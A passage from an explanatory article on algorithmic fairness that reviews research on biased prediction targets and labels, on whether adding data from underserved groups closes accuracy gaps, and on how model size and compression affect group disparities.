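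The simulated figure of 46.5% is a poorer guide to what a new label can achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict. Even the model trained on chronic conditions selected a group that was only 26.7% Black.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. The difference may be due to chance. Picking the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

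Obermeyer and colleagues describe their remedy as a change to the data, since labels are part of the data. In that sense LeCun could count the case as support for his view. But the hospital's records included plenty of Black patients and the costs were correct, so the mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need.

### Facts and verdicts

Cost and illness are obviously different, so developers could have anticipated that they might diverge. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem with two labels that seem logically equivalent.

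Suppose a school bans short skirts and wants software to enforce the ban. The developers could ask people whether each photo shows a short skirt and count every "yes" as a violation. Or they could show people the dress code and ask whether each outfit breaks it. Balagopalan and colleagues call answers to the factual question descriptive labels and answers to the question about the rule normative labels.

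The researchers wrote four simple codes, for clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building, and comments on an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For instance, a dog violated the building's code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive in appearance. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition. People who gave descriptive labels did not see the code, and nobody gave both kinds of label for the same code. People who gave normative labels first decided whether there was a violation, then marked which features justified their decision.

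People were more lenient when they knew they were judging a violation. On average, the share who found a violation fell by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, but by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. People were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features themselves. One possible reason was that they had more context, since an outfit that seems modest at a party may not seem so in an office. To test this, the researchers told another group what the clothes, meals, dogs or comments were for, but still asked only about the features. The difference from the normative labels remained.

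Small differences in how people judge features can become larger differences in how often the computer records a violation. If one "yes" is enough to record a violation, and someone has an independent 20% chance of answering "yes" to each of three doubtful features, the computer will record a violation 49% of the time. If the chance falls to 15%, it will record one 39% of the time.

The researchers trained the same type of model on each kind of label, then tested both on new cases with normative labels. Under all four codes, the model trained on descriptive labels was less accurate and more often predicted a violation where people saw none, even though it applied its rule consistently and had learned that rule from human answers.

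The wrong label reduced accuracy about as much as adding 20% to 40% random noise to the labels, or removing 50% to 95% of the training data. For the forum comments, a larger language model was 2.1% more accurate than the smaller one when both were trained on descriptive labels, but switching the smaller model to normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.5%. That comparison is less certain than the others because results for the comments varied considerably between training runs.

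Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people worry more about false accusations when their answer may harm someone. Calling a medium-sized dog large is a minor mistake, but saying that it can't live in the building affects its owner. If this is right, people use a higher cut-off when they judge violations, just as a lender does when a default costs more than a lost customer. Developers could raise the model's cut-off too, but they would need some normative labels to know how far to raise it.

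The effect may differ in size in other cases. The codes were fictional, the participants were online workers in the United States and Canada, and the researchers chose images and comments that arguably had at least one forbidden feature. Clear cases would probably produce less disagreement. In a preliminary check of the forum comments, the harshness did not fall mainly on one group. The model trained on descriptive labels predicted more violations than the other model did, by 13.5 percentage points for comments that mentioned men and 14.6 points for those that mentioned women, so comparing the groups would have missed most of the problem.

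### Past decisions as labels

Employers and universities already have many normative labels in their records of past decisions. These labels reflect real judgements but also preserve any prejudice of the people who made them. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) measured how much of this prejudice a model passes on.

The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct, then added a known bias that raised men's scores by b points on average and lowered women's by the same amount. They converted the CVs, essays, transcripts and reference letters into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and trained a model on these to predict the biased scores. They left out gender and other explicit demographic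 features, but another model could still predict applicants' gender from the embeddings almost perfectly.

To test for bias, they used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and other cues. According to their formula, the average difference between the predicted scores of the two versions should be

male score − female score = −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

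The term 2b is the bias in the labels. The factor 0.91 measures how strongly the embeddings reveal gender. Changing an application from female to male raised the estimated probability that the applicant was a man by 91 percentage points on average. With b = 1, the male version should score about 1.2 points higher, and with b = 2.5, about 3.9 points higher. If the embeddings revealed nothing about gender, the factor would be zero and the model would not pass on the added bias.

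The harm from a bad label therefore depends partly on the features, as it did in the medical images mentioned earlier. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports the same pattern on several standard datasets, with biased labels doing the most harm in the four where other features most strongly revealed group membership. In COMPAS and in Folktables, a collection of US census data, even the maximum label bias did not significantly change the gap between groups.

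The −0.64 in the formula is the difference that remained when the labels contained no added bias. It means the model slightly favoured women, although the estimate is imprecise. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that was more common among female applicants, so the model used gender as a substitute. A model with more features showed almost no such bias.

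Amazon once built a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing words such as "women's". This penalty alone is not enough to show whether the prediction target was the cause. The usual explanation is that the tool learned from prejudiced hiring decisions, but Isley and colleagues point out that it could have done the same with fair labels if the features left out qualifications that were related to gender.

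Their proposed remedy keeps the flawed labels but replaces the embeddings. Experts write hundreds of specific criteria, such as past coursework, work experience and the content of reference letters, and a language model scores each application on them. A second model then learns from past decisions how to combine the scores. In their tests, this method reduced disparities between groups and selected better applicants. It resembles the descriptive approach because the language model judges one feature at a time, but past human decisions, rather than a fixed if-then rule, determine how the features count towards the verdict. Experts still have to choose the criteria.

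### Whether a better target is available

Critics can usually name something a prediction target fails to measure, but developers need a replacement they can record for thousands of people. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. The care programmes were partly meant to save money, insurers already had good records of spending, and there is no single measure of health. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten of the most widely used tools by how well they predicted costs.

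The replacement labels also involve disputable choices. A count of chronic conditions gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one. Patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the count probably misses some illness among people with poor access to care. An index of health and cost needs a weight for each, and a hospital and an insurer may disagree about the weights. Even a perfect measure of illness could select the wrong patients, because the programme is meant for those who would benefit most, and hospitals only assume that these are the sickest.

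The choice of target often depends on what data are available. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, one of the researchers spent six months in 2017 with the data science team of a large American company. One of its businesses sold car dealers the contact details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan, and its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. They agreed that a good lead was one that a given dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions, so the team switched to predicting whether a person's credit score was above 500, because people above that score were much more likely to get a loan. The company had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as rough ranges. The models did little better than chance for people near the cut-off, and the company halted the project.

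At each step, the team replaced its target with one that was easier to measure. Nobody set out to rank people by credit score. A critic who objected to that target would have had to persuade the dealers to release their records. In such cases, the poor target is itself caused by missing data.

Some targets are still better than others. An employer may be able to find another definition of a good worker that serves the business just as well and excludes fewer people from a protected group. Barocas and Selbst told the commission that employers have to consider these effects from the outset to avoid them. Such effects are easier to measure in software. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that an algorithm's outputs are reproducible and its biases measurable under controlled conditions, whereas the source of a disparity in a human gatekeeper's "holistic judgment"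 is nearly impossible to isolate. A hospital can train one model for each candidate target and compare which patients the models select, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

But they could tell which selection was better only because they also had diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings to compare with the scores. A court that wants to replace arrests as its measure of crime has no equivalent record of who committed crimes without being caught.

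## Does more data from the underserved group close the gap?

If a gap between two groups exists because the training data contains too few examples from one group, adding examples from that group should shrink the gap. This is the main prediction of the data view, and researchers have tested it on commercial products, medical images, online comments and hospital records. Sometimes the gap almost disappeared, but in other cases the extra data made no difference or did harm.

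### Face analysis after the first audit

In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini used the photos from the *Gender Shades* audit to test new versions of the three products it had covered (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Error rate for darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |

The error rate for lighter-skinned men stayed below 1%, so the gap between these groups shrank by nearly the same amounts. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men. The contrast suggests that the audit prompted the improvements, but nobody had tested these two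 products in 2017, so they may also have improved since then.

It is less certain that new training data caused the drop in errors. IBM and Microsoft both implied that it did, but did not disclose what data they had added or whether they had also changed the algorithm. A new cut-off between "male" and "female" cannot be the whole explanation, because that would have reduced errors for women by increasing them for men, and errors fell for both. The companies did not have the test photos, but the first audit had described how to assemble a similar set, so they could have tuned their products to similar photos.

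In the re-audit, Microsoft's new version classified the same photos of darker-skinned people almost perfectly. This rules out the explanation, suspected by some people, that the photos were too poor to classify, and it means that most of Microsoft's earlier errors were avoidable.

### Changing only the balance of men and women

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognise 14 diseases in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They kept the training set the same size and changed only the share of women, which was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They also matched the number of cases of each disease between images of men and women, so differences in base rates could not affect the result.

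Models trained only on men were consistently worse at diagnosing women, and vice versa. Even when a quarter of the images came from the minority sex, average performance for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times with different random samples and found the same pattern with two other types of network and in a second dataset, CheXpert.

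A balanced training set worked about as well for women as one containing only women, and the same was true for men. Half of the women's images could therefore be replaced with images of men without measurably worse results for women. This fits the scaling formula described earlier, in which part of a group's error falls as examples from any group are added.

These experiments show that the balance of the data can matter, but a gap can remain after the data is balanced. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the same two datasets in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, using only one image per patient because some patients had well over a hundred X-rays. For several diseases, models performed better on one sex whatever the training mix. In the NIH data, for example, they detected a collapsed lung more reliably in men than in women even when trained only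 on women's X-rays.

One hypothesis was that breast tissue causes the gap by obscuring part of the lungs. Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, which removed the breasts, but the gap remained. The gap for collapsed lungs was also reversed in CheXpert, with better results for women. A purely anatomical cause should have the same effect in both datasets.

The researchers then trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only when they tested on NIH images, regardless of where the training images came from. This suggests a problem with the NIH test data, perhaps in the quality of the images or the labels. A program had extracted the labels from written reports, and it could misread "no change from previous" as "no disease". If such mistakes are more common for one sex, part of the measured gap comes from errors in the test data,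 and more training data will not remove that part.

Other medical studies have found little effect of the training mix. *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues, 2022) tested 11 proportions of men and women in training data for detecting COVID-19. The sex ratio had slight effects, and age had more consistent but also small ones. However, all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the other images from a separate collection. A model could partly distinguish the two sets by differences in how the hospitals took the images, and the patient's sex would then matter less than in a real diagnosis.

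*Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes an approved skin cancer system that was trained mostly on images of men but showed no significant difference in performance between the sexes on a balanced test set. In the chest X-ray reports studied in *FairLLaVA* (2026), White patients were the largest group but never had the best results. Black patients almost always had the best results, though there were less than half as many of them. A group's share of the data is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will serve it, but these comparisons do not show what would happen if the share changed.

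### When a group's share makes no difference

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to predict when balance matters. They used four datasets: coloured pictures of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, images of skin lesions, and online comments that might be toxic. For each dataset, they trained a base model on a random sample, then retrained it on 11 training sets of equal size, in which a group's share rose from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps.

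The researchers fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy against the share of retraining examples that came from the group. A slope of 0.14 means accuracy is about 14 percentage points higher when all the retraining examples come from the group than when none do. In the three real datasets, slopes ranged from zero to 0.14. The table gives some of the average slopes from retraining the whole model.

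| Dataset | Groups | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Women and men | 0.004 |
| Chest X-rays | White and non-white patients | −0.003 |
| Chest X-rays | Side and front views | 0.034 |
| Skin lesions | Women and men | 0.058 |
| Skin lesions | Two sets of image sources | 0.129 |
| Comments | With and without a mention of gender | 0.023 |
| Comments | With and without a mention of sexual orientation | 0.094 |

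For comparison, groups formed at random had slopes between −0.010 and 0.008. By that standard, the patient's sex and race made no difference for chest X-rays, but sex did for skin lesions.

The chest X-ray experiment differed from Larrazabal's, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Its base model had already been trained on 33,237 chest X-rays, about half of them of women, so even when the retraining data contained no women, the model had been trained on about 16,000 images of them. When Alloula and her colleagues trained models from scratch instead of retraining only the last layer, the effects were about ten times as large. A developer who starts with a model already trained on many examples from a group should therefore expect less benefit from adding more.

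Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations of why some groups benefit more than others. A group might benefit more if it was rare in the original training data, if the base model served it badly, or if one of the two labels was much more common than the other within the group. None of these explanations predicted the results in every dataset. For instance, patients with support devices such as tubes made up less than a quarter of the original chest X-rays but gained almost nothing from a larger share. The second and third factors correlated strongly with the results for the comments, so those explanations may hold in some settings, but a developer could not rely on them in a new one.

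The latent separation hypothesis is one proposed explanation of when more data from the underserved group helps. A neural network turns each image or text into a list of numbers, its representation, and the last layer uses this list to make the decision. If X-rays of women and men with a disease produce similar lists, and so do X-rays of women and men without it, a last layer fitted to men will also work for women. If the lists differ between women and men, the last layer must be fitted to examples from both.

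In the coloured-digit experiment, half of the digits were red and half green, and the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. Colour does not affect the answer, and the representations of red and green digits were about as similar as those of two random groups. Changing the share of red digits had almost no effect. But the representations of digits below five differed from those of higher digits, because a digit's shape matters to the task, and accuracy for either group fell sharply when its share became small.

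Part of the hypothesis has a mathematical proof. Take the cases that share a true label, and compare how often the representations from each group fall in any given region. Let ε be the largest difference for any region and either label. It is 0 if the groups have identical representations and 1 if they do not overlap at all. For two models that differ only in their last layers, Theorem 5.3 states that

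|difference in a group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy for positive cases and the accuracy for negative cases. The proof treats each last layer as a boundary that divides the representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. Within each label, the share of a group that falls in the correct region is within ε of the share for everyone with that label. Each model's accuracy for a group is therefore within ε of its overall accuracy, so two models' accuracies for that group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. If ε is 0.05 and the models' overall accuracy differs by one percentage point, their accuracy for a group can differ by at most 11 points.

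The theorem assumes that the representation stays fixed and developers retrain only the last layer. A large ε permits a large effect but does not guarantee one. The theorem is least useful to a developer who already has a large gap, because it can never show that more data would fail to close it. By the same reasoning that supports the theorem, one model's accuracy cannot differ between the two groups by more than ε. If the gap is 20 percentage points, ε is at least 0.20, and the theorem allows the group's accuracy to change by 40 points or more.

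Researchers also have to estimate ε. Alloula and her colleagues compared the groups on one number of the representation at a time and averaged the results. This can make the estimate too low by missing differences that appear only in combinations of numbers, while small samples push the estimate up. For the skin lesions, the calculated limit was always above 50 points, far more than any change they observed.

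The experiments support the hypothesis better than the theorem does. In all three real datasets, groups with more distinct representations were more sensitive to their share of the data. This also held when the researchers retrained the whole model or started from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93. When they added a training penalty that made the groups' representations more alike, the effect of the training mix disappeared, which suggests that separation is a cause of the sensitivity. But overall accuracy fell from 79.4% to 73.7%, so few developers would want to use the penalty as a remedy.

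A developer can measure separation before collecting any data. Alloula and her colleagues did so for two large models, each trained by another team on over a million medical images. As they predicted, balancing the retraining data by X-ray angle or scanner type raised the average accuracy of the groups by about three percentage points, while balancing by sex or race did little. They warn that companies could misuse such results to avoid paying for data on marginalised groups. A finding about White and non-white patients is also weak evidence about the many groups within the non-white category.

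### Adding patients from other hospitals

In these experiments the total amount of data was fixed, so each extra example from one group replaced one from another. A hospital with too few patients from some group would rather add records than replace existing ones, and the extra records often have to come from other hospitals.

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) showed that adding data from other sources can improve or worsen a model's overall performance, not just its performance for particular groups. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care and measured how reliably each model ranked patients who died above those who survived, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding data from one hospital raised the score at a second hospital by 0.08 but lowered it at a third by 0.01. At another hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the score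 from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar instead lowered it to 0.826.

Two of the same researchers then examined the effect on ethnic groups. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used records from 12 American hospitals, each with over 2,000 intensive-care patients. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients and tested it on 400 others. They then added 1,000 patients from another hospital and retrained the model. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more patients from the same hospital.

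The effects varied by group. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for Black and White patients but reduced it for those recorded as "Other". At a second, adding data improved accuracy for White patients but sometimes reduced it considerably for Black patients and those recorded as "Other", even when the new records came from the same hospital. More local data usually helped, but it was rarely the best of the 12 options.

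Some of this variation is probably chance. About 5% of patients at the first hospital were in the "Other" category, or around 21 people in a test set of 400, so one wrong prediction changes the group's accuracy by almost five percentage points. Averaging over five rounds of testing reduces this problem but does not remove it. Chance also helps explain why local data rarely came first, since the best of 11 uncertain results will often beat a single result that is just as good on average.

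Tan and colleagues tested three simple rules for choosing a source. A developer could pick the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients, the one with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients from the group most resemble the local ones. To measure similarity, they trained a second model to predict which hospital a patient came from. The less accurate its predictions are, the more similar the hospitals are.

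With logistic regression and a model based on decision trees, none of the rules reliably predicted which additions would help. With a neural network, all three rules worked for Black patients but not for the other groups. The failure of the similarity rule is surprising because the 2024 study had found a modest correlation between similarity and overall performance (−0.30 between distance and the change in the score). That correlation may be too weak to detect in small groups.

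The researchers repeated the analysis with data from a Boston hospital, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three sources. Adding emergency patients to the data for urgent admissions raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 4.2 for Black patients, though the urgent records included only 17 Black patients. The published correlations for this dataset may be unreliable because the tables appear to be misaligned. For example, they list the accuracy changes for all patients beside the changes in the share of White patients, and the other groups are shifted in the same way. When the figures are paired correctly, the correlation for Black patients is about −0.25 across nine combinations, so there is still no sign that a larger share helped.

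### Mean discrepancy and calibration

Tan and her colleagues propose a different explanation, based on how often a model predicts the outcome in each group. The mean discrepancy is the difference between the share of a group for whom the model predicts death and the share who die. If 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 4%, the discrepancy is six percentage points. At least 6% of the predictions must then be wrong, so accuracy cannot exceed 94%. In general,

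mean discrepancy ≤ 1 − accuracy

In Shen and colleagues' data, adding data that reduced a minority group's discrepancy also tended to improve accuracy for that group. They report death rates among male patients ranging from 1.6% to 9.8% across hospitals, so records from other hospitals can easily make a model underestimate or overestimate local patients' risk of death.

But the relationship is partly built into the definitions. The discrepancy is the difference between the numbers of false positives and false negatives, divided by the size of the group, while the error rate is their sum divided by the same number. If a model misses many deaths and raises few false alarms, the two figures are almost equal. Like the underestimation score, the discrepancy compares only totals, so a small one does not mean that the model is accurate. The researchers suggest choosing the source that reduces the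 discrepancy most, but to find it a developer has to train a model with each source and test it on the group. The same test would measure the model's accuracy for the group directly.

Calibration can also correct a model that predicts too many or too few deaths. After training, the researchers used 200 further patients, from the same mix of hospitals as the training data, to adjust the scores to match the observed death rates. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of additional hospital.

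| Choice of source | Calibration | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | No | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best | Yes | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | No | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median | Yes | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | No | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst | Yes | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

Tan and her colleagues conclude that added data and calibration generally work best together, but the gain varied by group. White patients did better with calibration in every row. For Black patients, calibration improved the median result but worsened the best and worst results. For patients recorded as "Other", it improved the best result but made the worst one much worse. Because the calibration is based on only 200 patients, it mostly reflects the largest group, and it may also carry over the death rate of the added hospital.

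The researchers also report that choosing a good source matters more than calibrating. But they compared the best source without calibration to the worst source with it, which favours source choice. They identified the best source from the test results, so a hospital could not count on finding it in advance.

### Data from the same source and from elsewhere

Irene Chen, who co-wrote the 2024 and 2026 studies, was also lead author of the 2018 paper that introduced the method of splitting an error gap into noise, statistical bias and variance. In that paper, she and her colleagues argued that developers should often collect more data instead of constraining the model. The later results do not refute this, because their argument was about extra data from the same distribution as the existing data, which they thought developers could often get. Tan and her colleagues assume that most developers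 have already used up such data.

A simple calculation shows why the source matters. A hospital wants to estimate the risk of death for a group of patients whose true risk is 10%. It has records of 100 such patients and can add 100 more. The table shows the expected squared error of the estimate, in squared percentage points.

| Records | Statistical bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 local patients | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
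| 100 more local patients | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 100 from a hospital with a risk of 8% | 1.0 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 100 from a hospital with a risk of 4% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 12.2 |

Doubling the number of local records halves the variance without adding bias. Adding records from another hospital also reduces the variance, but it pulls the estimate towards that hospital's risk. If the local risk is 10% and the other hospital's is 8%, the average of the combined records is 9%, and this small bias is worth accepting for the lower variance. If the other hospital's risk is 4%, the bias adds more error than the lower variance removes.

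The balance also depends on how much local data there is, so the same outside data can improve the estimate for a small group and worsen it for a large one. With 1,000 local patients, the squared error is only 0.9, and adding 1,000 patients from the hospital with a risk of 8% would raise it to 1.4. Data from that hospital helped when there were only 100 local patients. In a real model, features may explain some of the difference between hospitals and so reduce the bias, but recorded features rarely explain all of it.

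This accounts for much of the disagreement between the studies. Larrazabal's images of men and women came from the same collection, so adding more of one sex did not bring in another hospital's equipment or records, whereas the records that Tan and her colleagues added usually did. Their same-hospital control avoided this problem but kept the local mix of patients. At the hospital where the control sometimes harmed Black patients, 1,000 more records would include only about 46 from Black patients.

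Artificial data also comes from a different distribution than real data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 computer-generated scans, balanced by sex and age, to real ones. Adding them to all 58,499 real scans raised the score of the worst-served of ten groups from 0.17 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. With only 500 real scans, the same addition made the results worse, as the artificial scans then outnumbered the real ones by 80 to 1.

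Developers can also select outside records more carefully. *Beyond Pooling* (2026) proves that combining all the records from several sites, or a random sample of them, preserves the differences between the sites. Matching, which selects comparable cases from each site, can filter out those differences. But it leaves fewer records to train on, so it is of limited use for a group that is rare at every site.

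### How to test a particular case

Because no simple rule predicts the result, a developer with an error gap should try a small amount of new data before paying for a lot. The model, its settings and the test cases should stay the same throughout. If the developer can get 500 new examples of each kind, four versions of the training data would answer most of the question:

| Training data | Purpose |
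|---|---|
| Current data | Starting point |
| Current data and 500 from the group, same source | Tests the data view directly |
| Current data and 500 from other groups, same source | Shows whether any extra data would do |
| Current data and 500 from the group, another source | Shows whether outside data is a good substitute |

If the second version reduces the group's error much more than the third, the model needs more examples from that group. If both reduce it equally, the developer can buy whichever data is cheaper. If the fourth reduces the error less than the second, the difference is due to using another source.

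The developer should train each version several times on different random samples, because a single model may do better or worse by luck. The test set also needs enough members of the group who come from the place where the institution will use the model. If the error rate is 20%, its margin of uncertainty (one standard error) is about two percentage points with 400 people and nine with 20. Someone should check a sample of the test labels, since mistakes there can create a gap or hide one, as the chest X-rays showed.

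A developer who cannot get new examples can instead remove half of the group's examples and train again. If the group's error hardly rises, doubling the original number will probably not reduce it much. This is only a rough guide, because a group's error can change suddenly with its share of the data, as it did when the learner in the lending example switched rules. Giving group B's records more weight in a few trial runs would have revealed that jump. If the group's error stays the same in all these tests, the developer should look for the cause in the model, the features or the labels.

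## Does a larger model close the gap?

If a model fails a group because it cannot represent the group's pattern, a larger model should work better for that group and a smaller one worse. Researchers have tested this by shrinking working models to see which groups lose accuracy, and by training the same kind of model in many sizes.

Large neural networks are slow and need a lot of memory, so companies routinely compress them before running them on phones or cheaper servers. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight less precisely. The training data stays the same, so any new errors come from the change to the model.

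### Removing 95% of the weights

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. During training, they removed the weights closest to zero, a few at a time, until 95% were gone. Accuracy fell only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but some error rates rose much more than others.

| Error rate | Full model | Pruned model | Relative rise |
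|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, men | 0.93% | 1.39% | 49.5% |
| False positives, women | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6.3% |
| False negatives, men | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8.4% |
| False negatives, women | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40.3% |
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24.5% |
| All errors, women | 7.15% | 8.92% | 24.7% |

Hooker and her colleagues emphasise the false positives. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training photos and blond women 14%. The researchers conclude that pruning preserves overall accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on rare groups.

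The other rows make this less clear. A false positive here is a man without blond hair whom the model labels blond, and men without blond hair are common in the data. Mistakes about blond men are false negatives, which rose proportionally less for men than for women. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

The effect of age is easier to see. Errors rose by 36% for people not labelled young and by 21% for young people. The false positive rate doubled among older men, from 1.12% to 2.25%, but hardly changed among young men.

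### Using compression to find mistakes

Many datasets do not record who belongs to which group, so the researchers also proposed an audit that needs no group labels. It looks for examples on which full and compressed models disagree.

Researchers trained 30 full networks and 30 pruned ones, then flagged every photo for which the majority answer differed between the two sets. Removing 30% of the weights led to 555 flagged photos, and removing 95% led to 5,057. Photos with rare attributes were more common among the flagged photos than in the data as a whole.

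A second version ranks all the photos by how much the answers shifted. If 27 full networks and 12 pruned ones label a photo blond, the "blond" and "not blond" counts each differ by 15, so the score is 30. An expert can then inspect the highest-scoring photos, perhaps the top 1%.

Accuracy on the flagged photos was only about 50%. The method partly explains this, because when two majorities give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one must be wrong. The ranking is better evidence, since a photo can score high without the majority changing. With 30% of the weights removed, accuracy was 94.8% on all photos, 63.6% on the top tenth and 55.4% on the top hundredth.

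The audit misses people about whom the full and compressed models make the same mistake. It also finds nothing in training data that every network fits perfectly, and it requires dozens of trained networks. Checking where a single full network is uncertain may find many of the same cases with less computation. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh, 2023) found that a full network was much more likely to be uncertain about the flagged photos than about others.

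### Better pruning

Iofinova and her colleagues also tested whether pruning has to increase bias. They used the same photos and type of network but trained it for longer, on all 40 attributes recorded in CelebA. They removed the smallest weights across the whole network instead of the same share from each layer. With 95% of the weights removed, average accuracy was 91.3%, slightly higher than the full network's 90.4%.

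They measured bias amplification, which is how far a model exaggerates the link between an attribute and a group. If men make up 60% of the people with a double chin but 65% of the people the model predicts have one, the amplification is 0.05. On average, amplification changed little until pruning had removed about 90% of the weights, rose slightly between 90% and 95%, and rose more clearly after that.

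The most heavily pruned networks were also less certain. Removing 99.5% of the weights roughly doubled the share of predicted probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. These networks predicted the rarer value of an attribute 81% as often as it occurred, compared with 90% for the full network. Cunningham and Delany measured the same kind of underestimation. Adjusting the cut-off for each attribute, without using sex or age, almost eliminated the amplification in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed.

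In networks trained to predict only "oval face" or only "big nose", amplification with respect to sex was three to four times as high as in the jointly trained network even before pruning, and pruning hardly changed it. Training on one attribute instead of 40 therefore affected amplification more than removing most of the network's weights did. Perhaps learning 40 attributes at once forces a network to represent faces in more varied ways.

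This weakens the claim that compression inevitably harms rare groups. It does not refute the earlier results, because bias amplification and the underestimation score both compare only totals.

### Compressed speech models

The image networks could adapt to pruning because training continued while the weights were being removed. Retraining large models is expensive, so companies often compress trained models without retraining them.

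*Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tests compression on Whisper, OpenAI's family of speech recognition models. Removing half the weights from the largest model raised the word error rate (mistakes as a share of words spoken) by 7.9 percentage points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers. If each mistake takes five seconds to correct, the difference in correction time between the groups grew from 30 to 64 seconds per minute of speech. Measured differences in background noise did not explain the disparity.

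Pruning increased the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates most in the largest model, and reduced it in the smallest. If a shortage of weights were the problem, pruning should have widened the disparity most in the smallest models. The largest model has 1.55 billion weights, so with half of them removed it still had about 20 times as many as the smallest. Pruning a trained model can damage patterns it has already learned, even if a model of the reduced size could have learned them from the start.

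Results from distillation support this explanation. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one, so the small model can make the best use of its weights. Distillation narrowed the gaps between groups in 21 of the 27 settings that Ginjala and colleagues tested.

However, a smaller ratio between two groups' error rates does not always mean that the worse-served group has gained. Quantizing one of the smaller Whisper models raised the error rate from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African accents. The ratio fell from 2.6 to 2.3, but the difference grew slightly, from 15.3 to 15.5 points.

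In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) removed whole layers from a Whisper encoder connected to a language model, then retrained the connection. The table gives word error rates on the same speech dataset.

| Layers removed (of 32) | All speakers | Asian speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 13.7% | 27.2% |
| 2 | 21.1% | 13.1% | 28.1% |
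| 4 | 25.2% | 16.3% | 34.3% |
| 8 | 37.6% | 26.5% | 51.0% |

A company that looked only at the overall error rate would have preferred the model with two layers removed, although it made more mistakes with Black speakers. Removing eight layers increased the difference in error rates between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points. But both groups' error rates nearly doubled, so the ratio between them was still about two.

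In the unpruned systems, the worst-served group had roughly twice the error rate of the best-served group whether the encoder was small, medium or large, so a larger encoder did not close the gap. The results may not hold for every dataset, though. In a second collection of recordings, gaps between accents remained after pruning but did not clearly widen. The researchers also trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

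### Compressed language models

If Hooker's explanation is right, a compressed language model should lose rare facts before common ones. Wu, Semenova and colleagues tested this in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), using 11 compression methods and three models of 8 to 9 billion weights. They asked the models about well-known and obscure subjects and calculated retention, the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's.

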